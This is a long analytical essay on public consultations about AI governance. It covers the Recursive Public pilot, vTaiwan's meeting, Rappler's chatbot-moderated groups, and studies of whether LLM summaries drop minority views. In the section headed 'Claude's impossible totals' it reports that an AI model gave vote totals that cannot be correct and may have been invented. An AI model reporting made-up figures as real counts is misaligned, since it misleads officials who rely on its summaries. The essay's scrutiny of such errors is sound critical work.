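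These labels came from 2023 language models, which newer ones have long since surpassed, and the tool soon changed too. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a later version that uses a language model for more of the work. The model reads all the material, writes a list of topics and subtopics, files each participant's claims under them, and merges duplicates. The report sorts topics by number of claims, which makes sense for a busy official but puts concerns that only a few people raised near the bottom.

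Turan and McKenzie, who worked on the tool, warn that language models may soften participants' opinions because the models are trained to avoid offensive output. Their main safeguard is to link each claim to the words it came from, so that readers can check it. They also suggest asking participants to confirm that a summary reflects their views.

### Whether summaries keep minority views

When the Recursive Public pilot began, researchers mostly worried about how much text a model could process. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), from the group behind Polis, reported that limits on input length significantly affected the quality of results. Models can now process far more text, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have turned to studying what the models leave out.

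The most direct test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). Its researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. They also collected 4,500 human judgements of summaries, using 3,600 to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures a particular person's opinion, and the other 900 to test it. To study minority views more closely, they gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each contributor whether their view differed from that of most Americans.

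All the models represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to identify minorities by the unusual content of their opinions, such as the argument that tariffs restart public conversations about race. The average gap for these minorities was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For people picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The two minority groups contained largely different people, since someone can feel alone with a common opinion or hold a rare one without knowing it.

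The bias is consistent but not enormous. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were about 0.07 apart in overall quality. The scoring model is also imprecise. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human judgements, compared with 0.20 for the next best model, and it might give lower scores to hesitantly expressed opinions. Still, the study gives good reason to expect that an unchecked summary will underplay dissent. It also found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 and then stopped improving, so a model that can read thousands of comments does not necessarily make good use of them.

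Larger models tended to write better summaries in that study, but better summaries may not treat different views more fairly. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on sets of news articles from different political sides and found that medium-sized models were often fairer than larger ones. This is only indirect evidence about public consultations, since the models were summarizing news.

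A summary can also correctly report who supports and opposes something but give only a partial picture of their reasons. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with average accuracies of 93% to 96%, but their lists of themes differed widely. One model found an average of 137 themes and another 237, and the overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this difference may come from models using different words for the same theme. But lists from the same model with differently worded instructions overlapped more, at 0.13, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

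The researchers also gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts. The models' deepest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list had only hidden them, because a comment that made several arguments still had to go in one category. An official who receives a table from a single model could not tell that another model would have organised the public's views differently.

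Language models are better at summarising the public's views than at standing in for the public. *DOCKET* (2026) compared people's comments on proposed American regulations with comments written by language models. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of people's, and claims from personal experience fell to 0.8% of the models' total. *DOCKET* warns that a model summarising 100,000 comments could have the same legalistic slant. That is plausible, but the comparison did not test which points models keep when they summarise other people's comments.

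Some remedies require fairly few resources. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a line of research on organising opinions into an explicit structure before a model writes any prose, so the model does not have to judge the balance of views while writing. Najera and colleagues propose running several models and having a person read the comments on which the models differ. In a trial with 40 comments, they showed a reader the labels all four models had produced and let the reader revise their own labels. The reader's revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had suggested.

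## What did the Recursive Public pilot find among its international and youth groups?

The Recursive Public team believed that a single consultation could not govern AI, because new questions would keep arising after it closed. A government can consult the public about taxis, change the rules and leave them alone for some years, but a rule written for a text-only chatbot may be of little use once the chatbot can see, speak or spend money.

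The team's answer was to make deliberation recursive, feeding each deliberation's output into the next. Flynn Devine and colleagues contrasted this with the usual practice of taking one issue to one group, in one period, for one output. In a recursive process, participants can add issues to the agenda as they come up. Organisers link many deliberations, so far more people can take part than in any one of them. Participants see earlier conclusions and can revise them, and organisers write up the results differently for different audiences, such as engineers and lawmakers. According to Luciano's *Collective intelligence and AI governance*, Devine told a webinar that public participation needs to move as fast as the technology.

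vTaiwan's earlier deliberations had ended with a formal moment of consensus. For AI, vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed a process with no fixed end date. They would take "snapshots" of opinion on 6 October and 24 November 2023 and feed them back into the discussion.

Some evidence supports consulting the public repeatedly. OpenAI reported that many of its ten teams found public opinion changing often, even from day to day. In another team's project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause that AI policies should be updated regularly. But if opinions change daily, some of the difference between two rounds of consultation will be noise, and OpenAI also wanted a process thorough enough to capture values that change slowly. A discussion without an end also gives decision-makers no obvious moment to respond. The Uber consultation led to new rules partly because it ended, with talks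 between the parties and a decision by a ministry.

### Six steps and three groups

The pilot's design had six steps:

1. Recruit an international group, an international youth group and a group in Taiwan.
2. Ask participants online what the priorities for AI governance should be.
3. Summarise their answers, using both analysts and language models.
4. Send contentious subjects to a second deliberation, called a "deep dive".
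5. Summarise where participants agree and disagree.
6. Give the results to OpenAI, return them to the participants and publish them.

The deep dive used the question about human rights and local culture from OpenAI's list of examples. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), a philosophical assessment of projects like this one, describes the question's subject as one of the priorities that emerged from the agenda-setting discussion. However, the team had chosen the question in its grant proposal, before any participant voted. At the September Demo Day, the team also said that its processes were at different stages, with some online and some already face to face. The pilot therefore did not use participants' priorities to choose the next question, a step that is central to recursion.

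The team had almost no recruitment budget. It planned to spend about 80% of the grant on its technology and facilitation staff, and it relied on "snowballing", where people who hear about a project pass the invitation on. It recruited the international group through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of the Democracy Network and Effective Altruism London. Effective altruism is a movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The youth group came from a global youth network at Chatham House.

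The organisers also preferred people who were used to deliberating, arguing in the proposal that newcomers often lack the skills to participate effectively in a short project. This was reasonable for a 14-week pilot, but it makes the pilot a weak test of whether the method would work with the general public.

The international group had 528 people from 52 countries, but 52% of them (about 275) were from the United Kingdom, leaving an average of five from each of the other 51 countries. About 65% were men, and the same share were aged 25 to 54. Academia and education accounted for 21%, technology for 15% and non-profit organisations for 10%. About half (52%) said they worked in or around AI.

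Devine and colleagues defended this mix by citing vTaiwan's principle of bringing together all the affected parties, and they were encouraged that so many people from outside AI had joined. The principle is harder to apply to AI than it was to Uber. In 2015, organisers could list the parties to the Uber dispute and check that each had come. No such list existed for AI because almost everyone has some stake in how it behaves, and a group in which half the members were British and half had AI-related jobs clearly missed many of those people.

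It is also unclear how many people voted. The three groups add up to 1,067 people, and the team said it had engaged with more than 1,000, but elsewhere in the same report, Devine and colleagues put participation in the digital consultations at "700+". The larger figure may include people who signed up and answered the background questions but never voted. If everyone in the youth and Taiwanese groups voted, a total of 700 to 800 voters would leave only about 160 to 260 in the international group.

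The vote counts also suggest a small international turnout. The six statements that the team presented as examples of strong agreement each drew between 46 and 87 agree or disagree votes, from a group of 528. This is partly because there were 389 statements to vote on. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff found that participants answer more statements when the number looks achievable than when Polis gives them a very long list.

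### What the international group agreed on

The agenda-setting discussion addressed the question "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?", as worded in a conference programme (mySociety, 2024). Of the 389 statements, 307 (79%) reached firm consensus, meaning at least 70% agreement. Agreement was at least 90% on 171 of the 389 (44%).

Some of these statements had very few votes. Only 250 of the 389 met the minimum for the team's map of ideas, which was six votes with about 75% on one side. So at least 57 of the 307 must have had five votes or fewer, or agreement barely above the 70% threshold.

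The team used Talk to the City to sort the statements into nine themes and found the most agreement on three. On digital rights, which covered data, privacy and transparency, participants voted 75 to 6 for legislation to make the use of AI transparent. On AI and power, they voted 83 to 4 that global regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community. On the environment, they voted 68 to 5 that governance should consider AI's energy demands and physical infrastructure.

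Most of these proposals are easy to agree with because they require little. A call to involve four kinds of organisation does not specify who decides when they disagree, and a company can "consider" its energy use without reducing it. The digital rights theme included more demanding proposals that companies should ask permission before training models on people's data and pay them for it, which would be expensive for a company like OpenAI.

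Several themes concerned nature, including one on the interests of animals and ecosystems. Talk to the City groups statements without counting the people who wrote them, so a few enthusiastic writers can produce a whole theme. These themes therefore don't show that most participants put the environment first.

Devine and colleagues named geopolitics, democratisation and security, and international governance as the more divisive themes. But they based this comparison on a map that excluded every statement without a large majority on one side. The themes they called divisive had fewer statements above 90% but still contained a good deal of agreement. For instance, participants generally thought that countries were already in an AI arms race and that someone should prevent it.

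The sharpest disagreements had appeared earlier. According to OpenAI's transcript of the Demo Day, the team said participants had been divided over statements about pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and about focusing on existential risk. These divisions probably mattered more to OpenAI than the near-unanimous vote for transparency, because it was working towards very advanced AI. If the statements stayed as divisive as they were in September, the 75% rule would have removed them from the map.

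### The youth group and local culture

The youth group discussed the deep-dive question in Polis for two days. The team's analysts concluded that about half the participants generally favoured universal principles and about half favoured adapting to local conditions.

The report gives votes for four statements. The percentages below leave out people who passed.

| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
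|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools should reflect local traditions when answering in very religious countries | 144 | 106 | 58% |
| ChatGPT should obey a country's laws even where the country does not respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 28% |
| ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should depend on the country | 55 | 207 | 21% |
| AI should not make decisions in ethical dilemmas | 102 | 36 | 74% |

A modest majority accepted local adaptation when the statement mentioned religious traditions, but nearly four in five opposed it when the statement mentioned women's rights. These votes do not look like an even split between two camps. At least 24 people must have held both views, because 144 accepted adaptation to religious traditions and 207 rejected different answers on women's rights, which makes 351 votes in a group of 327. The true number is probably higher.

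A person can consistently hold both views. An assistant could take account of local customs when someone asks about food, holidays or manners, and still give the same answer everywhere about whether a woman may own property. Many participants may have wanted this kind of local adaptation within limits set by human rights. Knowing that would be more useful to a developer than knowing that opinion was divided, but four statements out of more than fifty are not enough to establish it.

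Devine and colleagues reported that only two of 51 statements reached firm consensus in this group, and that none reached 90%. The count of two probably understates how much participants agreed with one another. Excluding passes, 72% rejected the statement on national laws and 79% rejected the one on women's rights. Since 74% agreed with the one on ethical dilemmas, three of the four quoted statements had more than 70% on one side. The team must have counted only agreement, included passes in the total, or both. Strong disagreement is as informative as strong agreement to a company writing rules for its model, and the count may hide it.

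The number of statements is also uncertain. The report's summary gives 51, but its detailed account gives 59, of which 54 had at least ten votes. The team may have counted at different times or removed some statements, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

### Claude's impossible totals

The team also gave the youth group's data to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude sorted the statements into three themes and gave a count of agrees and disagrees for each.

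| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

These figures can't be the vote totals they appear to be. They add up to 925 votes on 54 statements, but the four statements quoted above already account for 919, which would leave six votes for the other 50.

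Claude's disagree counts are even more clearly wrong. It counted 203 disagrees across all three themes, but 207 people disagreed with the statement on women's rights alone. Even if Claude counted votes against local adaptation as votes for universal principles, its figures would still be wrong. The votes against the statements on national laws and women's rights would then give the universal theme at least 402 agrees, but Claude reported 281.

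The figures also cannot be numbers of people, each counted once, because the first theme has 367 agrees and disagrees combined, 40 more than the number of participants. Devine and colleagues do not explain how Claude arrived at its totals. Language models in 2023 were unreliable at adding long columns of figures, so Claude may have estimated the totals or made them up.

Claude's figures put support for universal principles at 77% of votes, local adaptation at 71% and regulation at 93%. The error would lead a developer reading the summary to conclude that universal principles and local adaptation were both popular, with nearly equal support. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the finding that only two statements reached 70% agreement.

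Devine and colleagues wrote that there was "strong alignment" between the human and AI summaries. That is fair for the general conclusions, since both the analysts and Claude found a divided group, but it can't be true of the numbers, which appear twice in the report without correction. The team intended its human analysis partly as a check on the automated summaries, but evidently did not add up the votes as part of that check. An ordinary program could have calculated the totals from the Polis data, leaving Claude only to sort statements by theme.

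Even sorting views into themes involves judgement. Lazar and Manuali point out that a summary selects and combines views, and at the extreme becomes a way of making decisions. Claude's themes treated universal principles and local adaptation as opposites, which made it harder to see that some participants wanted a mixture of the two. When the team asked for ways forward, Claude did suggest such mixtures, such as letting developers adapt a model to local conditions unless this violated "core" values, or giving countries some discretion within a global framework. The report records no vote by the young people on either of these proposals from Claude.

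### Why agreement fell

Devine and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two discussions to how broad each question was. They argue that people agree on general priorities for AI but may disagree about particular decisions. They cite similar results from a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI.

The explanation is plausible because someone who supports both human rights and respect for local culture can agree with a statement about each in a broad discussion, and only has to choose when a question sets them against each other. The youth group's votes fit this explanation, since support for adaptation dropped from 58% to 21% when the statement named women's rights.

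The comparison can't prove that the narrower question lowered agreement, because the team also changed the participants. Half of the first group were British and half worked in AI-related jobs, while the second group came from a youth network. If young people in that network disagree more on every topic, agreement would have fallen even on a broad question.

Differences between the participants probably affected how much they agreed. The Taiwanese and youth groups discussed the same narrower question about rights and culture, but the Taiwanese group reached firm consensus on 43 of 75 statements (57%), compared with 4% in the youth group. The question may have played a part too, since the Taiwanese figure is still well below the 79% in the international discussion.

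The discussions also had different statements. Gelauff argues that whoever sets up a Polis conversation shapes the result through the opening statements, the rules for accepting new ones and the choice of whom to invite. All of these could have varied between the pilot's discussions. The youth group's statements also received far more votes, between 138 and 269 on each of the four quoted, so the international discussion probably had more statements that passed 70% by chance because few people had voted on them.

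The team could have separated these causes by asking both groups both questions, or by randomly splitting one group and asking each half a different question. The two discussions produced very different levels of agreement, but the existing data are not enough to determine how much of the gap came from the question.

### How much of the process was recursive

The team tried some parts of its design. It ran discussions with several communities, let participants in the international group propose priorities, and used language models to condense what they wrote. Analysts summarised the deliberations and sent the summaries back to the community. Only the Taiwanese group, of the three, took its online results into an in-person meeting.

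The team did not show that one group's conclusions changed another group's discussion. The international group's priorities did not determine the deep-dive question. Devine and colleagues also report no second round of voting after people had seen a summary, which would have shown whether their opinions had changed.

The Taiwanese and international discussions ran largely separately. In moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, a transcript published by Taiwan's digital ministry, Cui described them as "two different tracks". He said that the Talk to the City analysis for OpenAI used only the international data, which was in English, and that the Chatham House side had done most of that work. As far as he knew, nobody had yet used the tool on the Taiwanese results. The team's future plans included machine translation, which might have let the groups respond to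 each other.

The Recursive Public team also hoped to automate recursion with software that would detect when a new subject emerged from a broad discussion and immediately suggest questions for a narrower one. In a slide deck from December 2023, after the pilot had ended, Lin and colleagues were still asking how AI could carry the takeaways of one conversation into the next.

Devine and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that they would need a longer period to "truly test" how the results of one process could feed into another. They also acknowledged that the pilot had fewer stages and less face-to-face discussion than vTaiwan's usual method. In g0v's *20240222 TiCTeC call for proposal* (2024), vTaiwan members preparing a conference talk wrote that they had proposed recursion because AI needed a more complex process than Polis and vTaiwan could offer. In 2023, the groups outside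 Taiwan got a simpler process, consisting of an online vote and a summary.

The team recommended a follow-up that would bring a few communities together to discuss one concrete decision by an AI company and give participants a limited share of the power to make it.

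## What happened when the pilot put its question to people in Taiwan?

The Taiwanese group worked on the same question as the youth group, about human rights and local culture, and vTaiwan's volunteers soon found it hard to use. Jia-Wei Cui later told participants that the question was very abstract and broad, and came with few concrete cases.

vTaiwan's *知識框架與素材 material*, a working note from the preparations, includes among its reading lists an answer to OpenAI's question that a chatbot seems to have written. The answer recommends upholding universal human rights everywhere and also customising responses where local law restricts LGBTQ content. It does not explain how a model could do both when the law violates those rights.

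### Turning a principle into cases

The volunteers planned the consultation at an online meeting on 26 July 2023. According to notes by vTaiwan (2023), they wanted to interview experts in the first half of August and ask each for situations in which AI might cause problems, now and in the future. One volunteer warned that the community lacked the capacity to reach 500 people, OpenAI's minimum for the whole pilot. Cui suggested looking for partners.

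Over the following weeks, volunteers collected ideas at their Wednesday meetups. They also interviewed scholars in law and social science, including Mei-chun Lee, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. From this they produced a discussion framework and learning material, which they sent to participants before the public meeting.

Feedback in the working note asked for statements that were slightly contentious and "Taiwanised", and that made clear what kind of AI they meant. The drafts included these:

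- If a comedian asks for jokes about LGBTQ people, the model should refuse and provide a warning and information.
- ChatGPT in China should filter out sensitive terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Tibet". (Another draft took the opposite position.)
- A story about the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan, should not fall back on tea-picking and folk songs.
- A request for wedding clothes should not produce only white Western gowns.
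- Developers should keep clients' information out of AI systems.

People can judge cases like these without knowing how a language model works, and can more easily see who might lose from each rule. But the volunteers also moved away from OpenAI's question. Some drafts were about copyright or company data, which have little to do with local culture, and privacy became one of the three topics at the meeting.

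### The online vote

Volunteers posted 30 seed statements on Polis, and participants added 45 more. By the time of the meeting, 188 people had cast more than 4,500 votes on these 75 statements, or about 24 per person and 60 per statement. The typical statement therefore received far more votes than the minimum of ten that the team accepted in its international discussion.

Polis sorted the voters into three groups. Cui's co-host Erica, a designer, said the organisers chose to focus on points of agreement rather than on what each group was like. She mentioned that one group strongly opposed having the AI refuse the comedian and also opposed filtering sensitive words in China. This group may have disliked restrictions on AI's answers in general, though two statements are weak evidence for that.

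Thirty-two percent of voters passed on the Chinese filter. Two people at the meeting explained why they had passed on various statements. Guan-ru, from a human rights group, often thought the answer depended on conditions the statement left out. A-gan, a researcher at a government-backed institute on technology and democracy, found some human rights questions too complicated for a few sentences. So at least some passes came from people who had thought about the question and wanted to give a qualified answer, which Polis does not allow.

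Erica presented the five most widely supported statements, each with more than 70% agreement. Roughly, they were that AI should be neutral, open and understandable, and that its training should not use customers' data or invade privacy. The final report by Devine and colleagues records 212 participants and 43 statements with firm consensus, two of them with more than 90% agreement. These figures are compatible with Erica's, since she showed only the top five statements and voting continued after the meeting.

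Devine and colleagues say that 36 more people joined the online discussion after the meeting, but the difference between 188 and 212 is only 24. An outdated slide cannot explain the discrepancy, because anyone who joined after the slide was made but before the meeting would make the later increase even smaller. The team may have counted participants in two different ways.

The number of statements stayed at 75, so it appears that no argument from the meeting became a new statement for the online group to vote on, although the pilot was built around recursion.

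### Who came on 24 September

About 40 people attended the public meeting, according to the final report, and vTaiwan's transcript lists 31 speakers, including the two hosts. Most came in person and a few joined by video. Among them were:

- Hung Sun-han, a member of parliament
- three people from the digital ministry
- the convener of an Indigenous students' alliance
- two members of an organisation for immigrants from South-East Asia
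- a worker from an LGBTQ hotline
- a representative of a women's foundation
- a union leader
- lawyers, academics, technology workers and visitors from Japan

The meeting lasted about two and a half hours. Participants introduced themselves by saying where they came from and what they hoped AI would do. Hung, for example, hoped it would be gentler. The hosts then gave a short briefing and led discussions on privacy, bias and localisation, showing the relevant Polis statements for each. Volunteers kept time, and the hosts tried to call first on people who had not yet spoken. Participants could also write comments in shared notes or through Sli.do, an online question tool. Others watched a live stream.

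vTaiwan had succeeded in bringing in many of the groups that its cases concerned, but they did not all speak equally. Lawyers, researchers and technologists did most of the talking. The women's foundation representative and a schoolteacher spoke only to introduce themselves, and the head of the immigrants' organisation said near the end that others had already made her point.

### Whose data, and fair to whom?

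Sanya, who worked in a bank's IT department and led a union, began the privacy discussion by questioning a statement about fair training data. Sanya asked who defines fairness and which group the data should be fair to. The organisations that can supply data to an AI system tend to have money and power, while minorities rarely get the chance. Cui moved these questions to the discussion of bias and opened with them.

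Teemo, who worked in medicine and already used a language model on the job, raised another objection, to a statement on the screen that would keep clients' data out of AI systems. He said a complete ban would make medical models very difficult to develop, because they have to learn from health insurance data, patient records or pathology results. Gui-zhi, from a group that explains law to the public, suggested that a hospital could keep patients' data in a separate database instead of putting it into a system open to everyone. The two had moved the discussion from whether to use personal data to the conditions for using it.

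Teemo also wanted to distinguish what a model may learn from what it may output. For instance, a model could learn every method of lighting a fire but refuse to explain one that would hurt people. The distinction also matters for personal data, but restricting only the model's answers would not satisfy someone who objects to a company holding the data at all.

A participant who had developed AI for the surveillance industry gave the example of Taipei's traffic cameras. The footage is public and the city encourages developers to use it, but people walking past do not know that they may be helping to build a product. The participant said that companies in the industry put technical development ahead of consent, and argue that their use of the footage is legal as long as nobody can find the original images online afterwards.

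Guan-ru then asked what should happen when someone withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on their data. Deleting a record from a database is simple, but the model may still reflect it. Ronny, a g0v member, proposed listing the data rights that are hard to apply to AI, such as the right to be forgotten, so that people could focus on those and leave the rest to existing rules.

Hung said that Taiwan's data protection law could barely deal with any of this. Government agencies disagreed on what counts as private, and a recent revision of the law had not settled the question. He tentatively suggested defining privacy by the harm that exposure could cause, which may be greater once AI can search and combine information. The law could then cover facts that seem harmless on their own. But people would have to predict the harm before they knew whether the law protected them, a drawback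 the meeting did not explore.

Participants also disagreed on how much the law could achieve. Chou Yi-cheng, an entrepreneur, expected that individuals would soon be unable to protect their data and that courts could not handle the number of cases. He thought this would leave only the AI systems' own controls. A-gan doubted that regulating in advance was so hard, and said companies should at least have to disclose what data they train on.

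### The comedian and the stereotype

The statement about the comedian had divided voters more than any of the other 74. Lin You-yu, convener of the Indigenous students' alliance, explained that a joke might matter because comedians have large audiences and some listeners cannot tell a joke from a fact. When Lin asked people where they had picked up false ideas about Indigenous people, some named friends or family, but most named the internet. Lin also said that schools teach little about checking sources, so students tend to believe what they find online. Erica asked whether this was really a problem with AI, since a search engine can spread the same material.

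Ronny accepted that a warning was necessary but opposed an outright refusal. A sociologist studying prejudice might need the same examples as the comedian, and the AI cannot reliably tell them apart because either could lie about their purpose. Guan-ru added that outside researchers have to request offensive material to test whether a model is biased. Tai Yu-hui, a university lecturer who had worked with homeless people, gave the example of American political comedians whose mockery can sound crude but criticises social problems.

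These are good reasons against a blanket refusal, but they do not remove Lin's concern, because the audience does not see the warning that the comedian gets when asking for the joke.

In another statement, the author wrote as a "new resident", a term that in Taiwan usually means someone who immigrated through marriage. The author did not want AI to keep grouping new residents with labourers and foreign workers. Hui-ying, from the immigrants' organisation, replied in writing that the prejudice came from the statement, not from AI. Hui-ying argued that migrant workers and foreign students are new residents too, and that the author was trying to escape a stereotype by distancing one group from another.

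Chang Cheng compared this to Chinese labourers in South Africa who had objected to being grouped with Black people. Tai had seen something similar among homeless people, some of whom wanted mainstream society to accept them and so insisted that they were clean. This exchange is one of the clearest examples of what the meeting added to Polis. A developer who saw only the votes might have adopted the statement as a request from immigrants, without learning that an immigrants' organisation found it discriminatory.

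The worker from the LGBTQ hotline said it was difficult to discuss finer points of bias when ChatGPT got simple facts wrong. The worker had asked it which public figures in Taiwan had come out, and its list included an actor who was not gay and had only made a film on the subject.

Several people opposed letting a technology company decide what counts as prejudice. Gui-zhi cited Facebook, which had removed acceptable posts after being pressed to police hate speech. She thought the state should provide a way for the public to decide which stereotypes to reject. One digital ministry employee, known as RR, doubted that governments or courts would do better than companies. RR wanted warnings, with the public able to help decide how they were worded and used. Guan-ru objected that companies could not leave the matter entirely to others, because United Nations guidance makes them responsible for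 preventing human rights harms from their products.

Guan-ru's objection is hard to avoid, because a company that declines to judge whether its model is biased still chooses the training data and still decides whether to leave a stereotype in place. Participants who didn't trust OpenAI to judge its own model could still reasonably want it to publish its tests and correct the problems that others identify.

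### How local should an answer be?

Gui-zhi thought some localisation was fairly easy. An image generator that offers only white gowns to someone planning a wedding in Asia is a poor product, so the company has a commercial reason to improve it. Human rights are harder because they are supposed to apply everywhere, and Gui-zhi was unsure that OpenAI was the right body to tell a religion or culture that it was violating human rights.

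Teemo, speaking as an LGBTQ person, said that time mattered as much as place. Ten years before Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage, Teemo would have found it devastating if an AI could work out from Twitter posts that two people were a couple, but ten years afterwards this might cause no problem. A rule for Taiwan could therefore become outdated. Teemo wanted communities to set and revise their own rules for AI output, as users of Taiwan's online bulletin boards do.

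Liu Chang-de, another academic, supported the principle but doubted it would work at this scale. Bulletin boards developed their rules from the bottom up in small communities, but rules for a language model used by a whole country would attract governments and large companies, which could overwhelm ordinary users.

Tai pointed out that citizens in China, the most obvious example, do not choose which keywords a chatbot blocks, because the government makes censorship a condition of entering the market. She also warned that a statement about following local norms resembled the Chinese government's argument against universal human rights. "Local culture" in such a case may mean the preferences of those in power, as it may in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

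RR suggested a switch that would let users choose whether to get localised answers and for which place or culture. This would help a person in Taipei who wants Taiwanese wedding clothes, but not someone in a country whose government decides which settings are available. A-gan saw a risk even where users are free to choose, because too much localisation could stop people from hearing views from elsewhere.

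### What the report recorded

Devine and colleagues summarised the meeting by listing one point of agreement and one dispute for each topic.

| Topic | Most participants agreed | Participants disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Rules on data use and privacy need updating for AI | Where the limits on using data should lie |
| Bias and discrimination | AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased or discriminatory | Who should have the final say |
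| Localisation | Users should be able to switch the output | Whether models should localise their output |

The hosts took no vote on these points, so "most participants" reflects the analysts' judgement. The transcript best supports the point about bias, which A-gan, Gui-zhi and Hung all argued for. The evidence of agreement on localisation is much weaker, since RR proposed the switch, Cui repeated the idea, and no other speaker explicitly endorsed it. Others may have supported it in the written comments, but the spoken discussion does not show a majority.

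Cui gave a somewhat different list in *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, an article for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. He said the whole process produced agreement that AI should be more culturally sensitive, that open-source systems should be encouraged, and that the public should be able to examine source code and training topics. He also said that participants at the meeting concluded that large technology companies should not monopolise the content of AI models. His list probably draws on the online vote as well as the meeting.

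Cui described three difficulties in running the consultation. Participants knew very different amounts about AI. Asking the public first produced uneven contributions, while starting with experts could discourage others from joining. The topics also overlapped, since biased output can come from training data, which also raises privacy questions. At the meeting, a digital ministry employee had complained that people were talking about training, use and legal rights all at once.

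Volunteers later used the software Talk to the City to build a report from the meeting's transcript and the Polis comments, and one of them announced it in vTaiwan's Slack channel on 2 November 2023. Six days later Ronny tested the tool on 500 comments from Join, the government's petition site. He found the result impressive but not accurate enough, because the tool had failed to put comments against same-sex marriage in their own cluster.

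### The missing respondent

The organisers had invited OpenAI to send a representative, but nobody came, so the meeting had no respondent. Cui mentioned this absence while answering the charge that the programme was for show, and said that OpenAI had taken part in a roundtable in Britain.

Participants had to guess about facts that OpenAI could have supplied. Guan-ru did not know how the company tested for bias at each stage of development. Nobody could say what OpenAI would do with a model after someone withdrew their data. The only relevant information Cui could offer came from an OpenAI seminar he had attended earlier that month. Researchers there had compared the political leanings of language models with American opinion polls. When he asked why they used only American data, they said they could not find comparably reliable polls for other countries.

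OpenAI's role also affected what people were willing to recommend. A-gan said that vTaiwan usually collected opinions for a government, which has some authority to settle disputes, and that advising a private company called for a different approach. A-gan would not ask OpenAI to rule on prejudice, and preferred a model that presented two or three views on political and cultural questions. Cui answered that vTaiwan was a community trying to influence OpenAI's decisions, not a consultant to the company. He promised to take the participants' views to its San Francisco headquarters the following week.

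Cui wrote in his article for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that participants saw the meeting as a rare chance to influence an AI developer but worried that the people in charge would not take them seriously. Notes kept by g0v show that, at a later meeting with Taiwan's human rights commission, vTaiwan named companies' lack of incentives and the unequal power between the two sides as problems with working with OpenAI.

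## How did Rappler consult Filipinos, and what did it learn?

vTaiwan spent the summer of 2023 turning OpenAI's question into cases that people could vote on. Rappler kept its question broad and asked small groups of Filipinos to talk it through, usually with a chatbot as the moderator. By 19 October it had held 15 sessions and collected 95 ideas for policy. It had also found that its software misheard people who spoke Philippine languages, sometimes badly enough to change what they meant.

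### Why a newsroom ran a consultation

Rappler's journalists had spent years investigating political manipulation on social media. Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, worked on one investigation that led Facebook to remove 220 pages, 73 accounts and 29 Instagram accounts, with a combined following of 43 million, according to *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, DW Akademie's interview with Hapal. Rappler drew on this work when it complained that technology companies did not understand the countries they operated in.

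According to Rappler, Gemma Mendoza told an audience in Iloilo that the newsroom would not have survived the attacks on it without the communities that supported it. MovePH, Rappler's civic engagement arm, maintains ties with those communities through roadshows and local projects, so Rappler had places outside Manila to look for participants.

At the chat room's launch in September 2023, Maria Ressa connected the project to the many elections due worldwide in 2024. She warned that if technology kept manipulating people, "we will elect illiberal leaders democratically", and those leaders would destroy democratic institutions from within.

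Rappler's invitation to the October sessions told readers that their answers would not only advise OpenAI but also inform its research on disinformation in the Philippines, which it was conducting with partners in a network called #FactsFirstPH. Rappler hoped for ideas that would promote "a healthy information ecosystem". Several of OpenAI's sample questions were about other subjects, such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support. Participants may have talked mostly about disinformation because they believed they were contributing to research on it.

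### Surveys, chat rooms and spoken discussion

Rappler started from the hypothesis that no single format could serve everyone AI might affect. Its preliminary report, *Making AI systems accountable through a transparent, grassroots-based consultation process*, describes online surveys and two kinds of focus groups, which are small, moderated discussions used to gather views in depth.

| Format | How people took part | Moderator |
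|---|---|---|
| Online survey | Through a pop-up on a website or a link shared with communities | None |
| aiDialogue session | By typing in a chat room | Rai, the chatbot |
| Combined session | By speaking and typing, online or in person | A person and Rai |

Rappler created Rai by instructing ChatGPT to act as a focus group moderator. Participants typed their opinions into the chat room. Rai summarised them, asked follow-up questions, and then suggested rules for AI based on the answers. Each online session in October was scheduled to last about an hour and a half.

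The follow-up questions are the main advantage of this format over a survey. Someone who writes that AI should be "transparent" might want companies to publish their training data, label AI-generated pictures, or explain why a program rejected a loan application. A survey would record only the word, but a moderator can ask which of these the person means, and a chatbot can do that in many rooms at once.

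Participants in the chat room were anonymous. Angelo, the Iloilo journalist who joined a session, relayed Rappler's explanation that anonymity would protect their privacy, reduce name-calling and keep the discussion on the subject. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes on the teams' September presentations, adds another possible benefit, which is that people may write things online that they would not want to say face to face.

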